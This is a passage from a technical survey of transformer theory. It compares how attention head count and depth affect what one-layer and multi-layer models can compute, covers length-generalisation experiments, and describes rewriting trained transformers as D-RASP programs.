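Finding both the smallest and the largest number in a list is different. A head that looks for the minimum should give small numbers much more weight than large ones, and a head that looks for the maximum should do the opposite. Hsu and Xu (2026), in *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation*, studied this task for lists of $n$ whole numbers between 1 and $M$, with a linear readout after the attention. Two heads can solve it with value vectors of about $8 \ln M$ dimensions. For a single head, they proved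 that

$$d\,(1 + p + \log_2 \ell) \;\geq\; \min\left\{ \lfloor 1 + \sqrt{M-1} \rfloor,\ \lfloor (n-1)/2 \rfloor \right\},$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions, $p$ is the number of bits after the binary point and $\ell$ is the largest allowed length of a value vector.

The proof lists the numbers from 1 to $M$ with the attention weight of each. Any such list contains about $\sqrt{M}$ numbers whose weights only rise or only fall as the numbers increase. If the weights rise, the smaller numbers get less weight, so their value vectors must be distinct enough for the readout to identify a minimum. If the weights fall, the same applies to the larger numbers and the maximum. Either way, about $\sqrt{M}$ vectors must be easy to tell apart, which takes many dimensions or high precision.

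A single head can do the task if it is wide enough to return the whole histogram. For 150 different numbers and lists of 50, the right-hand side of the bound is 13, which an ordinary head easily exceeds. The theorem shows that a second head reduces the width needed on large problems, but not that small models need one for lists of this size.

### A task where extra width does not help

Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026), in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, proved that one attention layer with $k$ heads and no feed-forward block can compute the parity of $k$ bits but not of $k+1$ bits, even with unlimited width and precision.

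The case of one head and two bits shows why. The model's answer depends on the sign of a fraction $s/d$, where $d$ is the sum of the attention weights before normalisation and is always positive. The numerator $s$ is a sum of terms that each depend on at most one bit, so

$$s(0,0) + s(1,1) = s(0,1) + s(1,0).$$

Computing parity would require both terms on the left to be at least zero and both terms on the right to be negative, which is impossible. With $k$ heads, putting the fractions over a common denominator gives products of $k$ factors. Each factor depends on at most one bit, so every product leaves out at least one of the $k+1$ bits, and a similar cancellation follows.

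In the solution for $k$ bits, head $j$ has the denominator $c + j$, where $c$ is the number of 1s in the string. A suitable sum of $k$ such fractions changes sign every time $c$ increases by one.

This exact head count doesn't carry over to GPT-2-style models, which have a feed-forward block. One head can compute the share of 1s, and a feed-forward network can compute parity from that share if it is large enough to alternate between the two answers up to the required length. In *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity*, Hsu (2026) proved that the trade-off is unavoidable when the readout is a ratio of polynomials of degree at most $p$. The number of heads times $p$ must then be at least $n/4$ for strings of $n$ bits. In either case the model has to grow with the input, which fits the earlier result that parity has no C-RASP program.

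### Retrieving several features at once

Yu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation*, studied a family of tasks in which the model must retrieve $D$ separate features from a sequence. The input is a sequence of $n$ vectors $x(1), \dots, x(n)$, and the target has the form

$$F_0(z_1, \dots, z_D), \qquad z_i = \min_{t \in S_i} f_i(x(t)).$$

Each $f_i$ measures some property of a vector, and $S_i$ is a set containing at least a quarter of the positions. The function $F_0$ combines the $D$ minima into one output. For example, $D = 2$ for the sum of the largest and smallest numbers in a list, because negating every number turns the maximum into the minimum.

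Their theorem covers a single layer with a feed-forward network before the attention and another after it. With $D$ heads of width 2, each head can retrieve one feature. The number of parameters needed for an error of at most $\epsilon$ then grows like $1/\epsilon^{\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ depends on how hard the functions $f_i$ and $F_0$ are to approximate but not on the sequence length. With $s < D$ heads of width $w$, the model needs at least on the order of $1/\epsilon^{k}$ parameters, where

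$$k = \frac{n/4 - s - D + 1}{(w+1)s + 1} - 1.$$

For example, with four features, three heads of width 8 and sequences of 1,000 vectors, $k$ is about 7.7. Halving the permitted error then multiplies the lower bound on parameters by about 200.

The lower bound rests on a counting argument. With fewer heads than features, at least one $f_i$ has its minimum in a region where no head's attention peaks. A very large number of sequences differ only in that region, and the heads compress each of them into a few numbers. Some pair of sequences must therefore give almost identical head outputs even though their answers are clearly different. A feed-forward network with bounded weights can separate the pair only if it is very large.

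A single head can avoid this bottleneck if its width is at least $n$ times the size of an input vector. It can then output the entire sequence, and the feed-forward network can do all the computation. However, the head is too narrow to hold sequences longer than those it was built for.

In the main experiment, the target was the sum of four maxima, each taken along a different fixed direction, so $D = 4$. The inputs were random vectors of four numbers. Yu and colleagues trained one-layer models with one to five heads on 8,000 sequences and validated them on 2,000, with a separate model for each length from 8 to 128. Each head had width 8, so adding a head also made the model wider. They therefore repeated the experiment with a total width of about 32, and then with two layers at that width. The table gives the validation error in millionths of the target's variance. The first two columns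 of results are averages over training runs.

| Heads per layer | 1 layer, width 8 per head, length 8 | Same, length 128 | 1 layer, total width about 32, length 8 | Same, length 128 | 2 layers, total width about 32, length 8 | Same, length 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70,100 | 145,000 | 17,500 | 30,300 | 212 | 428 |
| 2 | 7,310 | 14,700 | 7,170 | 10,200 | 7.2 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 694 | 1,580 | 211 | 477 | 8.2 | 3.5 |
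| 4 | 61 | 5.2 | 1.3 | 0.57 | 3.7 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 34 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 0.27 | 6.2 | 5.3 |

In the main experiment, the error roughly doubled between lengths 8 and 128 with one, two or three heads, but did not grow with four or five. The fixed-width results are stronger evidence that head count matters, because the error at length 128 fell from 477 with three heads to 0.57 with four, even though each head was narrower. When Yu and colleagues changed the task to three features, the sharp drop came at three heads.

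The theorem doesn't fully explain these results. For three heads of width 8 at length 128, $k$ is slightly negative, so the lower bound is vacuous. The experiment supports the idea that each feature needs its own head, but at lengths where the proof doesn't yet apply.

### Layers in place of heads

In the two-layer models, the error stopped growing with length at two heads per layer, again four in total. Yu and colleagues conjecture that efficient approximation requires the number of layers times the number of heads per layer to be at least $D$. On this view, a second layer can replace additional heads when the features are independent, because it makes no difference whether the model retrieves them at the same time or one after another.

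The deeper model also did better when the total number of heads was the same. At length 128, two layers with one head each had an error of 428, compared with 10,200 for one layer with two heads. The second layer may have helped by letting the model compute in sequential steps, or just by adding parameters.

There is a similar trade-off between heads and layers when a model matches longer contexts. To predict the next symbol from the last $k$ symbols, a model can use $k$ heads in the first layer, each recording one of the preceding tokens. *Unique Bigram Copy* is an example with $k = 2$. According to *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025), earlier work argued that models with few layers need a number of heads proportional to $k$, whereas three layers with one head each are enough for any $k$.

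### Heads in place of layers

The opposite exchange is harder when one step depends on the result of another, as in an induction head. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a single layer needs to be very large to do the work of an induction head. If a one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, embedding dimension $m$ and $p$ bits of precision does this at every position of strings of length $n$ over three symbols, then

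$$h\,m\,p = \Omega(n),$$

which means that the product must grow at least in proportion to $n$.

The proof turns the transformer into a way for two people to communicate. Alice has a string of $k$ bits and may send Bob one message. Bob wants to know one of the bits but can't tell Alice which. Her message must be at least $k$ bits long, because with fewer, two different strings would produce the same message, and Bob might want a bit where they differ.

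Together they can write a string that makes the transformer answer Bob's question. Alice's bits fill every second position. Bob puts a question mark before the bit he wants and a 0 before each of the others, and the string ends with another question mark. If Alice has 1 0 1 and Bob wants the second bit, the string is

```
0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?
```

The last question mark has one earlier copy, followed by 0, so an induction head outputs 0, which is Bob's answer.

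Neither person can see the whole string, but each can calculate part of every attention average. In a single layer, each key and value depends only on the token and its position. Alice can therefore average over her own positions and send Bob that average and the logarithm of those positions' total weight before normalisation. Bob combines this with his own part and finishes the computation. Alice sends about $m + 1$ numbers for each head, at a precision proportional to $p$, so her message has on the order of $hmp$ bits. Since she needs at least $k = (n-1)/2$ bits, $hmp$ must grow with $n$.

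This argument fails with a second layer because the first layer can copy information from Bob's positions to Alice's. The vector at each of her bits can then encode the token to its left, which she can't determine without knowing Bob's choice. When the alphabet has at most $n$ symbols, two layers with one head each are enough, with constant width and precision proportional to $\log n$. Huang and colleagues also recovered this two-step method from trained copying models.

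The bound limits heads, width and precision together. One head is enough if its width can grow with the string, because the head can return all the tokens and the output function can do the search. In the theorem, every head also has the full width $m$, whereas GPT-2 splits the width among its heads. Under GPT-2's layout, Alice would send only about $m + h$ numbers in total, so splitting the same width into more heads would barely increase the information Bob receives.

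The bound is weak at the lengths used to train small models. One head of width 64 with 16 bits of precision gives a product of 1,024, so the theorem doesn't rule out a one-layer solution for strings of a hundred symbols. It also doesn't directly cover *Unique Copy*, because the theorem's strings repeat the same three symbols.

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) gives a comparable result for one step of depth-first search on a graph of $N$ nodes. A single attention layer needs a product of heads, width and precision that grows like $N^2$. With two layers, a product on the order of $N \log N$ in each layer is enough.

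Some tasks that appear to need several steps can be done in parallel. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025), the model reads a symbolic version of a sentence such as "When Mary and John went out, John gave a book to" and must answer "Mary". A one-layer model with two heads learned this perfectly, although the task seems to require finding the repeated name first and then excluding it. One head attended to both names in the first clause, and the other to the later subject and the name that occurs only once. Two heads can also remove the need for a second stage in sorting, according to *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026).

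For inputs of bounded length, enough heads can in principle replace additional layers. Rajaraman and colleagues showed that $2^n$ heads in one attention-only layer can compute any yes-or-no function of $n$ bits. Almost all such functions need at least on the order of $2^n/n^2$ heads. Ignoring constant factors, that is about $4.5 \times 10^{11}$ heads for 50 bits. They left open whether any specific function needs exponentially many heads in one layer but only a moderate number in a network with a few layers.

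### From possible weights to trained models

These theorems are about whether suitable weights exist, not whether training finds them or whether the resulting model still works on longer inputs.

Because a trained model has a fixed size, the lower bound from Sanford and colleagues implies that every one-layer transformer fails at general induction beyond some length, although that length may be far longer than any tested in an experiment. A construction does not similarly guarantee success. The parity solution uses different weights for each number of bits, so a solution at 50 bits does not show how the same weights behave at 51. The histogram solution to *Most Frequent* is more useful for length generalisation because it uses the same weights at every length.

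Yu and colleagues report that error stops growing with length at four heads, but they trained and tested each model at the same length, so the experiment doesn't test generalisation to longer inputs. Their text-retrieval experiment also shows that more expressive models don't necessarily generalise better. With 64 candidate passages per query, going from one to 16 heads in a two-layer model raised training accuracy from 15% to 99.6%, but validation accuracy fell from 12.6% to 8.8%. Each head had width 32, so the 16-head model was also much larger.

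Extra heads may also make a solution easier to learn, even when one head could express it. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), more heads improved performance on two synthetic tasks, while deeper models did worse on one of them. The proposed explanation is that each head learns its attention pattern independently, so with more heads, at least one is more likely to learn a useful pattern. If this is right, a four-head model could train more reliably than a one-head model on a task that needs only one average.

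## Training experiments that vary layers and heads

Few training experiments vary both depth and head count and then test on longer inputs. Henry and colleagues ran the most controlled set in 2026, changing depth, width and head count one at a time on three families of tasks. They compared the results with their theoretical bound on how long the training strings must be. Two groups ran less controlled experiments in 2024, on addition and on answering questions from a list.

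### Three families of tasks

Each family has a number $k$ that sets the difficulty.

The alternating language $L_k$ contains every string with at least $k$ alternating blocks of a's and b's, whereas Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang require exactly $k$. For example, ababa has five blocks, so it belongs to $L_3$ here but not under their definition. The model outputs yes or no at every position, so its output should switch to yes at the first symbol of the $k$-th block and stay there. This takes at least $k-1$ layers, but one head per layer is enough.

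The alphabet language $A_k$ contains the strings over $k$ letters in which every letter occurs at least once. Over the letters a, b and c, the string aabac meets this condition only at its last position, where c first appears. Henry and colleagues' reference solution has one layer and a separate head for each letter. They have no proof that $k$ heads are necessary, but they found that models with fewer heads were difficult to train. They also point out that a head attending to two letters might miss a rare one, because its small share of the attention could be rounded to zero. This shouldn't matter much at the lengths in their experiments. A single wide head that averages over the whole string returns every letter's share, as in Most Frequent, and the feed-forward block only has to check that no share is zero. Models with fewer heads can therefore probably express a solution but have difficulty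 learning it.

In the induction task $IH_k$, the model says at every position, for each of the $k$ letters of the alphabet, whether that letter has already come directly after an earlier copy of the current letter. At the third position of abac, the current letter is a and ab has already occurred, so the answer is yes for b and no for the others. The reference solution has two layers, like an induction head. The models have no position encodings, so half of their heads are local heads that attend only to the position immediately to the left.

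### The default models

The sweeps start from models close to the smallest size that should be able to do each task.

| Family | Values of $k$ | Layers | Heads per layer | Width | Training length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_k$ | 4, 5, 6, 7 | $k-1$ | 1 | 256 | 86, 111, 135, 158 |
| $A_k$ | 10, 12, 15, 20 | 1 | $k$ | 360 | 37, 47, 62, 89 |
| $IH_k$ | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 2 | 1 local, 1 global | 256 | 92, 144, 211, 292 |

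Each model trained on 256 random strings of equal length for up to 2,000 passes through the data. Henry and colleagues chose the lengths so that about 80% of the $A_k$ strings contain every letter and about 80% of the $L_k$ strings starting with the letter $a$ contain $k$ blocks. On much shorter strings, the answer would nearly always be no. For $IH_k$, about half of the strings contain every possible pair of letters. Blocks in the $L_k$ strings are long because each symbol has only a 5% chance of differing from the one before it.

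Every configuration was trained with ten random seeds, and each model was tested on 2,000 strings with lengths such as 500 symbols or five times the training length. Task accuracy here covers every answer at every position.

They kept only the runs that reached perfect accuracy on their training strings, to match the learner in their theory. The sweeps therefore show whether a model that fits its training data also works on longer strings, and a configuration that rarely fits the data can still look good because of one or two runs. Other studies select even more strongly. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) covers 57 combinations of task and attention mask at three model sizes, and reports the best of five seeds for each configuration. The best seed is a reasonable measure of what a configuration can reach, but not of how it usually behaves.

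### Effects of layers, width and heads

No model with fewer than $k-1$ layers fitted its $L_k$ training strings perfectly, as expected from the depth theorem. Layers beyond that minimum sometimes improved both learning and generalisation to longer strings. On $A_k$, where one layer is enough, extra layers made generalisation substantially worse. Extra layers had done almost no harm in the experiment by Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, so the harm seems to depend on the task or the amount of training data.

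A second layer also adds weights, about a million at width 360. The width sweep gives a rough check on whether the extra weights alone caused the damage on $A_k$, because widening a model adds weights without adding a sequential step. Widening had little visible effect on generalisation in any family, and in some settings it helped the models learn. The number of weights is therefore an unlikely explanation, although Henry and colleagues did not give the deeper and wider models the same number of weights.

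A strict fixed-precision model, however, might need a second layer for $A_k$. On a very long string, the attention weight on any single letter rounds to zero. One known remedy uses one layer to pick out the relevant positions before their weights vanish and another to combine them. With 32-bit numbers, the problem arises only at lengths far beyond those in the experiments.

Adding heads had nearly the opposite effect. At fixed width, more heads per layer slightly harmed learning on $L_k$ and $IH_k$ but substantially improved it on $A_k$, even beyond the $k$ heads used in the reference solution. Models with fewer than $k$ heads had difficulty fitting even the $A_k$ training data. Training was still difficult with exactly $k$ heads, so Henry and colleagues gave the $A_k$ models 30 heads in their other experiments, or 20 when $A_{15}$ was the only task. At width 360, each head has 36 dimensions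 in a model with ten heads per layer and 12 in a model with thirty.

A plausible reason is that $A_k$ requires a model to detect $k$ different letters. If each head learns its pattern largely independently, two heads may learn the same letter, and a model with exactly $k$ heads then has none left for another letter. Spare heads reduce this risk. $L_k$ needs only one head per layer, so a second head brings no such benefit and halves the width of each. The $IH_k$ sweep is harder to interpret because it always added local and global heads in equal numbers.

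Extra heads also helped with sorting. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, two-layer models with two heads per layer generalised to longer lists at every width tested, while some single-head models failed.

### A bound on the training length

Henry and colleagues' theory compares a student, which is the model in training, with a teacher, which is any transformer that computes the target correctly. Both use numbers from the same finite set $\mathbb{F}$. If the two models agree on every string of up to $C$ symbols, they agree at every length, where

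$$C = \min(C_0, C_1), \qquad C_0 = B_s + B_t + 1.$$

$B_s$ and $B_t$ are the student's and the teacher's values of

$$B = r\,L\,D\,|\mathbb{F}|^{D_h+1}.$$

The other formula uses only the student's number of layers, $L_s$, and the size of the alphabet:

$$C_1 = \binom{|\Sigma| + r L_s}{|\Sigma|}.$$

$L$ is the number of layers, $D$ the width, $D_h = D/H$ the width of each head, and $|\Sigma|$ the number of symbols in the alphabet. The constant $r$ depends on the number format. Summing $r$ or more copies of any positive number overflows to infinity, so an attention head can't distinguish a count of $r$ from any larger count.

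The formula for $C_0$ comes from counting the facts about earlier positions that can affect a head's output. The output depends on the current position and on facts of the form "at least $t$ earlier positions have this key vector and this number in this entry of the value vector". There are $|\mathbb{F}|^{D_h}$ possible key vectors, $D_h$ entries, $|\mathbb{F}|$ possible numbers for each entry, and $r$ thresholds. This makes $r D |\mathbb{F}|^{D_h+1}$ facts over the $H$ heads of a layer, and multiplying by the number of layers gives the total.

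Once such a fact is true, it stays true as the string grows. In the shortest string on which the student and the teacher disagree, each symbol before the last must make at least one new fact true. Otherwise, deleting that symbol would leave the rest of the computation unchanged and give a shorter string with the same disagreement. The string therefore can't be longer than the total number of facts in both models, plus one for the symbol at which they disagree.

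$C_1$ depends on nesting, not width. Each layer adds at most $r$ nested conditions of the form "at some earlier position", and the binomial coefficient limits how often new symbols can change the truth of any condition with that much nesting. For a fixed alphabet, $C_1$ grows roughly as the number of layers to the power $|\Sigma|$, so adding layers increases it more when the alphabet is large. Using unrealistically small numbers, doubling $rL_s$ from 12 to 24 raises $C_1$ from 91 to 325 with two symbols, but from about 650,000 to 131 million with ten.

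Depth appears in both formulas, and Henry and colleagues proved that any bound of this kind must grow at least linearly with it. Head count appears only in $C_0$, through $D_h$. Going from ten to thirty heads in the $A_{10}$ model lowers the exponent in the student's term from 37 to 13. Whether this affects $C$ depends on which formula is smaller. With evenly spaced numbers, $r$ is about half of $|\mathbb{F}|$. This makes $C_1$ far smaller than $C_0$ for the ten-head model, so adding a few heads would not change the bound. Floating-point numbers have a much larger $r$ for the same $|\mathbb{F}|$, which can make $C_0$ the smaller of the two.

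Real training uses a random sample of strings rather than all of them. Most random strings of length $C$ are uninformative, because they don't make enough new facts true. Just above the threshold, the guarantee requires on the order of $|\Sigma|^C$ samples. Lengthening the strings to about $|\Sigma| \cdot C$ makes most of those samples unnecessary. The experiments on $L_6$, $A_{15}$ and $IH_7$ generally followed this pattern, and for a given total number of training symbols, the most accurate models usually came from fewer, longer strings.

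### How well the sweeps fit the bound

The bound gives a training length that is always sufficient, so a model that needs a much shorter one does not contradict it. The bound would still be useful if changes in $C$ matched changes in accuracy, but the results on this are mixed.

The bound allows the training strings needed for generalisation to get longer with each extra layer. Only $A_k$, which has a large alphabet and doesn't need a second layer, followed this pattern. $L_k$ and $IH_k$ sometimes improved with more layers. Adding heads at fixed width lowers $C_0$, which is consistent with the improvement on $A_k$ but not with the slightly worse results on $L_k$ and $IH_k$.

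The width results fit $C_0$ least well. Widening a model without adding heads also widens each head, which increases $C_0$ exponentially, yet Henry and colleagues found that this did not consistently hurt performance. The width results also weaken the idea that extra heads help on $A_k$ because they are narrower. If narrower heads helped, narrower models with the same number of heads should have improved too. The spare-heads explanation fits both results better.

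The size of the task had a clearer effect than the size of the student. With the same six-layer student, going from $L_4$ to $L_7$ generally required more and longer training strings. Part of this is unavoidable, since a string with seven blocks averages well over a hundred symbols and a model can't learn where the answer changes from strings in which it never changes. In the other two families, a larger $k$ also means a larger alphabet, and in $IH_k$ it means more answers to get right at each position, so the comparison doesn't isolate the number of heads or the width the task needs.

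The bound also does not apply to the standard tasks Binary Majority and Most Frequent, because a fixed-precision transformer in this sense can't compute majority at every length. For models with local heads, such as those for $IH_k$, only a larger version of $C_0$ is available.

### Program size and the number of training strings

A model may also fail because it was trained on too few strings, even if they were long enough. In *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*, Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026) related the size of a C-RASP program for the task to the number of training strings that is sufficient. They studied a learner called Guess & Check, which Henry and colleagues also used. This learner repeatedly draws all of a model's weights at random until the model gets every training string right. It is too slow to be practical, but it favours whatever behaviour the largest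 share of weight settings produces, as gradient descent may also do to some extent.

Zhu and Chiang (2026), in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, calculated the share of weight settings that let a one-layer transformer of fixed width solve a task exactly at length $n$. For majority, this share shrinks in proportion to $1/(n \log n)$. For a lookup task called INDEX it shrinks like $1/n^3$, and for parity it is zero. Tasks with smaller shares are also harder to generalise in practice, though the calculation covers only one-layer models.

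Rizvi-Martel and colleagues start from a program with nesting depth $n$ and $m$ variables. They assume a teacher that runs it with $n$ layers, one head in each, and a width of $2m + c$, where $c$ is a constant. A larger student computes the same function whenever a certain $M$ of its weights have the right values, whatever the others are. If each weight has $Q$ possible values, a random draw succeeds with probability at least $Q^{-M}$. From this it follows that

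$$N \;\geq\; \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(M \log Q + 3 \log \frac{2}{\delta}\right)$$

training strings are enough to bring the error rate below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$.

An extra layer in a student of width $d$ adds $(2m+c)(2d+1)$ to $M$. The layer is harmless as long as it writes nothing into the part of the residual stream that holds the program's results, so most of its weights can take any value. For a one-layer teacher of width 10 and a student of width 64, $M$ is 3,482 if the student has one layer and 4,772 if it has two. With 256 possible values per weight and a 1% error rate, about 1.9 million strings suffice for the one-layer student and 2.6 million for the two-layer student. The second layer doubles the number of weights in the student's layers but raises the number of strings that suffice by only 37%.

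The result for C-RASP programs assumes a student with one head per layer, but Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also give a general formula for $M$ with several heads. Under that formula, splitting a fixed width among more heads slightly reduces $M$, as long as each head is still at least as wide as the teacher's. This is because a head the program doesn't use only has to be silenced, while one it uses must also compute the right attention scores.

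This theory gives little reason to expect surplus layers or heads to do much harm. But it doesn't explain the result on $A_k$, because it covers only new strings from the training distribution, not longer ones. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also ran no experiments. They say their worked example, a program for balanced brackets, requires seven layers because they count its seven operations as its depth. The program's nesting depth is two, so two layers should be enough.

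### Addition with twelve combinations of layers and heads

In *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) trained models to add lists of numbers, using two aids that make the task much easier. One is a scratchpad, in which the model writes the running total after each number, starting from zero and with the digits reversed. For 57 + 48 + 96 it writes 000, 750, 501 and 102. The other is position coupling, which gives matching position labels to digits that belong together. One set of labels marks a digit's place (units, tens or hundreds), and another marks which number in the list it belongs to.

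Cho and colleagues kept the method the same and trained models with one, two, four or six layers and two, four or eight heads per layer. The training data had 2 to 10 numbers of 1 to 10 digits each, and the tests went up to 30 numbers of 30 digits. The smallest model, with one layer and two heads, did worst. It handled more numbers than in training but failed as soon as the numbers had more digits. The other eleven combinations did much better, with no overall trend as layers or heads increased.

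Two of the best models had only four heads in total, one with a single layer of four and the other with two layers of two. The two-layer, two-head model reached a median accuracy of at least 90.0% on every combination of list length and digit count, while the lowest median for the six-layer, eight-head baseline was 67.8%. If these lowest scores came from the longest problems, the difference per token is small. Those problems require 1,023 correct tokens in a row, so both models would have got more than 99.9% of individual tokens right. Cho and colleagues suspect that no trend appeared because of random variation between training runs.

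They also constructed weights for a one-layer, four-head model that solves the task, whose width grows only logarithmically with the number of digits and the length of the list. This fits the success of the trained one-layer, four-head model. The construction does not prove that two heads are too few, so the smallest model could still have failed because of its training.

The addition results agree with Yu and colleagues' conjecture that performance depends on the total number of heads when a model retrieves several independent features. With the scratchpad, the model mainly has to find one digit in the list and one in the last running total. Position labels identify both digits, so neither lookup depends on the other, and it should make little difference whether the heads are in the same layer or in successive layers. Without the scratchpad, the model has to attend to a digit from every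 number at once, and accuracy beyond the training range was near zero with every position scheme that Cho and colleagues tried.

### Sequence tasks that need stages

Chen and Zou (2024), in *What Can Transformer Learn with Varying Depth?*, studied tasks whose steps depend on each other. In the question-answering task, the input lists question-answer pairs and then repeats one of the questions, and the model must output its answer. For example, given "A=1 B=2 A=", it must output 1. In template matching, the model must recognise a pattern such as "two equal symbols, then a different one", whatever the symbols are. A third task combines these two, and the model must find the earlier example with the same pattern and return its answer.

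One-layer models did no better than guessing on any of the three tasks, although they could memorise a fixed set of labelled sequences. Two-layer models learned question answering and template matching but stayed at chance on the combined task. Three-layer models learned the combined task, and four-layer models learned it faster.

Chen and Zou proved that a one-layer model can't answer every question correctly, however many heads it has. Their models have no feed-forward blocks, and the attention uses the function $\max(0, z)$ instead of softmax, so the weight on one token doesn't depend on the others. The last token is always the same "=" sign. The difference between the scores of the answers 1 and 2 is therefore a sum of two parts, one that depends only on the list and one that depends only on the question. If the list is "A=1 B=2", the question part must be larger for A than for B, but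 if the list is "A=2 B=1", it must be larger for B. The question part is the same for both lists, so it can't meet both requirements, and adding heads only adds more terms of the same kind. A two-layer model with one head per layer can answer every question correctly, using the same two steps as an induction head.

They proved that three layers can solve the combined task, but they did not prove that two layers can't. The evidence against two layers is therefore only that the two-layer models failed in experiments, and such models might succeed with a different training procedure.

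These experiments are good evidence that depth matters for tasks with steps that depend on earlier ones, but they test new combinations of symbols rather than longer inputs. The theoretical constructions would not extend to longer inputs, because they reserve one dimension of the residual stream for each position in the string.

| Task | What varied | What stayed fixed | Effect of more layers | Effect of more heads |
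|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_k$ (Henry and colleagues) | Layers, width and heads, one at a time | The other two, training length, 256 strings | Too few to fit the data below $k-1$; above that, sometimes better | Slightly worse |
| $A_k$ (same study) | As above | As above | Much worse on longer strings | Much better, even beyond $k$ |
| $IH_k$ (same study) | As above, with equal numbers of local and global heads | As above | Sometimes better | Slightly worse |
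| Adding lists of numbers (Cho and colleagues) | 1 to 6 layers combined with 2 to 8 heads | Training data, scratchpad, position labels | No overall trend | With one layer, four heads succeed and two fail; otherwise no trend |
| Question answering (Chen and Zou) | Layers | Input format; no test on longer inputs | One fails, two succeed | None can rescue a one-layer model without feed-forward blocks (theorem) |
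| Question answering with templates (same study) | 1 to 4 layers | As above | Two fail, three succeed, four learn faster | No separate result |

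## How a trained transformer is rewritten as a short program

Training experiments show whether a model answers correctly on longer inputs, but not how. Two models with the same accuracy could use different methods, and a four-layer model could use only one of its layers. Identifying the algorithm requires analysing the trained weights. In 2023, Lindner and colleagues built Tracr, a compiler that turns a RASP program into transformer weights. In 2026, Huang and colleagues presented a decompilation method that turns ordinarily trained transformers into programs. It first translates the whole model into a D-RASP program, which can be millions of lines long, and then removes the parts that make little or no difference to the model's output.

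### The language

D-RASP has two kinds of variable. An activation variable $v$ holds a vector $v(i)$ of $d(v)$ numbers for every position $i$. A selector $\alpha$ holds an attention score $\alpha(i,s)$ for every pair of positions $i$ and $s$.

Every program starts with two activation variables. The vector token$(i)$ has one entry for each symbol in the alphabet, with a 1 for the symbol at position $i$ and 0 everywhere else. The vector pos$(i)$ has one entry for each of the $T$ positions the model has room for, with a 1 in entry $i$ and 0 everywhere else. In the string BOS o b r o SEP, token$(2)$ has its 1 in the entry for o, and pos$(2)$ in the second entry.

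Four operations produce everything else.

| Operation | Result | What it represents in the model |
|---|---|---|
| `select(q=u, k=v, op=A)` | $\alpha(i,s) = u(i)^{\top} A\, v(s)$ | one part of a head's attention score |
| `select(k=v, op=b)` | $\alpha(i,s) = b\, v(s)$ | a part of the score that depends only on the key |
| `aggregate(s=α1+...+αp, v=w)` | $\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, w(j)$ | the average that a head returns |
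| `element_wise_op(v1,...,vm, func=f)` | $f(v_1(i), \dots, v_m(i))$ | a feed-forward block |
| `project(inp=v, op=A)` | $A\, v(i)$ | one contribution to the scores for the next token |

The weights in *aggregate* come from a softmax over the sum of the selectors:

$$a_{i,j} = \frac{\exp\left(\alpha_1(i,j) + \dots + \alpha_p(i,j)\right)}{\sum_{j' \le i} \exp\left(\alpha_1(i,j') + \dots + \alpha_p(i,j')\right)}.$$

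With no selectors, every score is zero and *aggregate* returns a plain average. *Project* can also add a fixed vector that doesn't depend on the input. The program adds all the projected scores, and a final softmax turns the totals into next-token probabilities.

Here *select* gives any real number for each pair of positions, as attention does, whereas in the original RASP it gives only true or false. Large numbers can still produce hard selection. For example, in `select(q=pos, k=pos, op=A)`, $A$ could have the entry 10,000 wherever the key's position is one less than the query's, and 0 elsewhere. The exponential of 10,000 is so much larger than that of 0 that the next *aggregate* returns, in effect, the vector at the previous position. Together, this *select* and *aggregate* perform the first step of an induction head.

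### The relation to C-RASP

C-RASP programs handle counts and true-or-false properties, whereas D-RASP variables can hold any real numbers. Huang and colleagues proved that the two languages define exactly the same functions under three restrictions on D-RASP: the program doesn't use pos, every *aggregate* and *element_wise_op* rounds its output down to a fixed number of bits, and every matrix entry in *select* and *project* is either $-\infty$ or the logarithm of a positive fraction.

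The last restriction makes every attention weight a ratio of whole-number combinations of counts. Suppose each a gets a score of $\log 2$ and each b a score of $\log 3$. After $A$ a's and $B$ b's, the a's receive $2A/(2A+3B)$ of the attention. This share is at least one half exactly when $2A \geq 3B$, a comparison C-RASP can make. Rounding leaves only finitely many possible outputs, so a C-RASP program can test for each in this way.

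The C-RASP comparison "at least as many a's as b's" translates into three D-RASP operations. An *element_wise_op* writes $+1$ at each a and $-1$ at each b, a uniform *aggregate* averages these numbers, and a second *element_wise_op* checks the sign of the average. Rounding down keeps a negative average negative, as in the construction by Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang.

A trained model almost never meets the condition on logarithms exactly, because its weights are rational numbers and the exponential of a non-zero rational number is always irrational. This gap is technical, since logarithms of rational numbers can approximate any real number arbitrarily closely. But the theorem is about what the language can express, and does not show that a particular extracted program has an exact C-RASP equivalent.

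### Making layer normalisation linear

The translation splits the model's computation into separate contributions and follows each one. Layer normalisation makes this difficult because it divides by the standard deviation of the whole vector. Suppose two heads each contribute $(2, -2)$ to the residual stream. Each vector has a standard deviation of 2 and normalises to $(1, -1)$ on its own, so adding the normalised vectors gives $(2, -2)$. But normalising their sum, $(4, -4)$, gives $(1, -1)$.

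Huang and colleagues therefore replace the divisor with a constant:

$$\frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x) + \epsilon}}\,\gamma + \beta \quad \longrightarrow \quad (x - \bar{x})\,\gamma' + \beta.$$

Here $\bar{x}$ and $\sigma^2(x)$ are the mean and variance of the vector's entries, $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the learned scale and shift. The new constant $\gamma'$ comes from a short round of training that keeps the model's predictions as close as possible to the originals. The result is a linear map and a shift, which the matrices in the next block can absorb.

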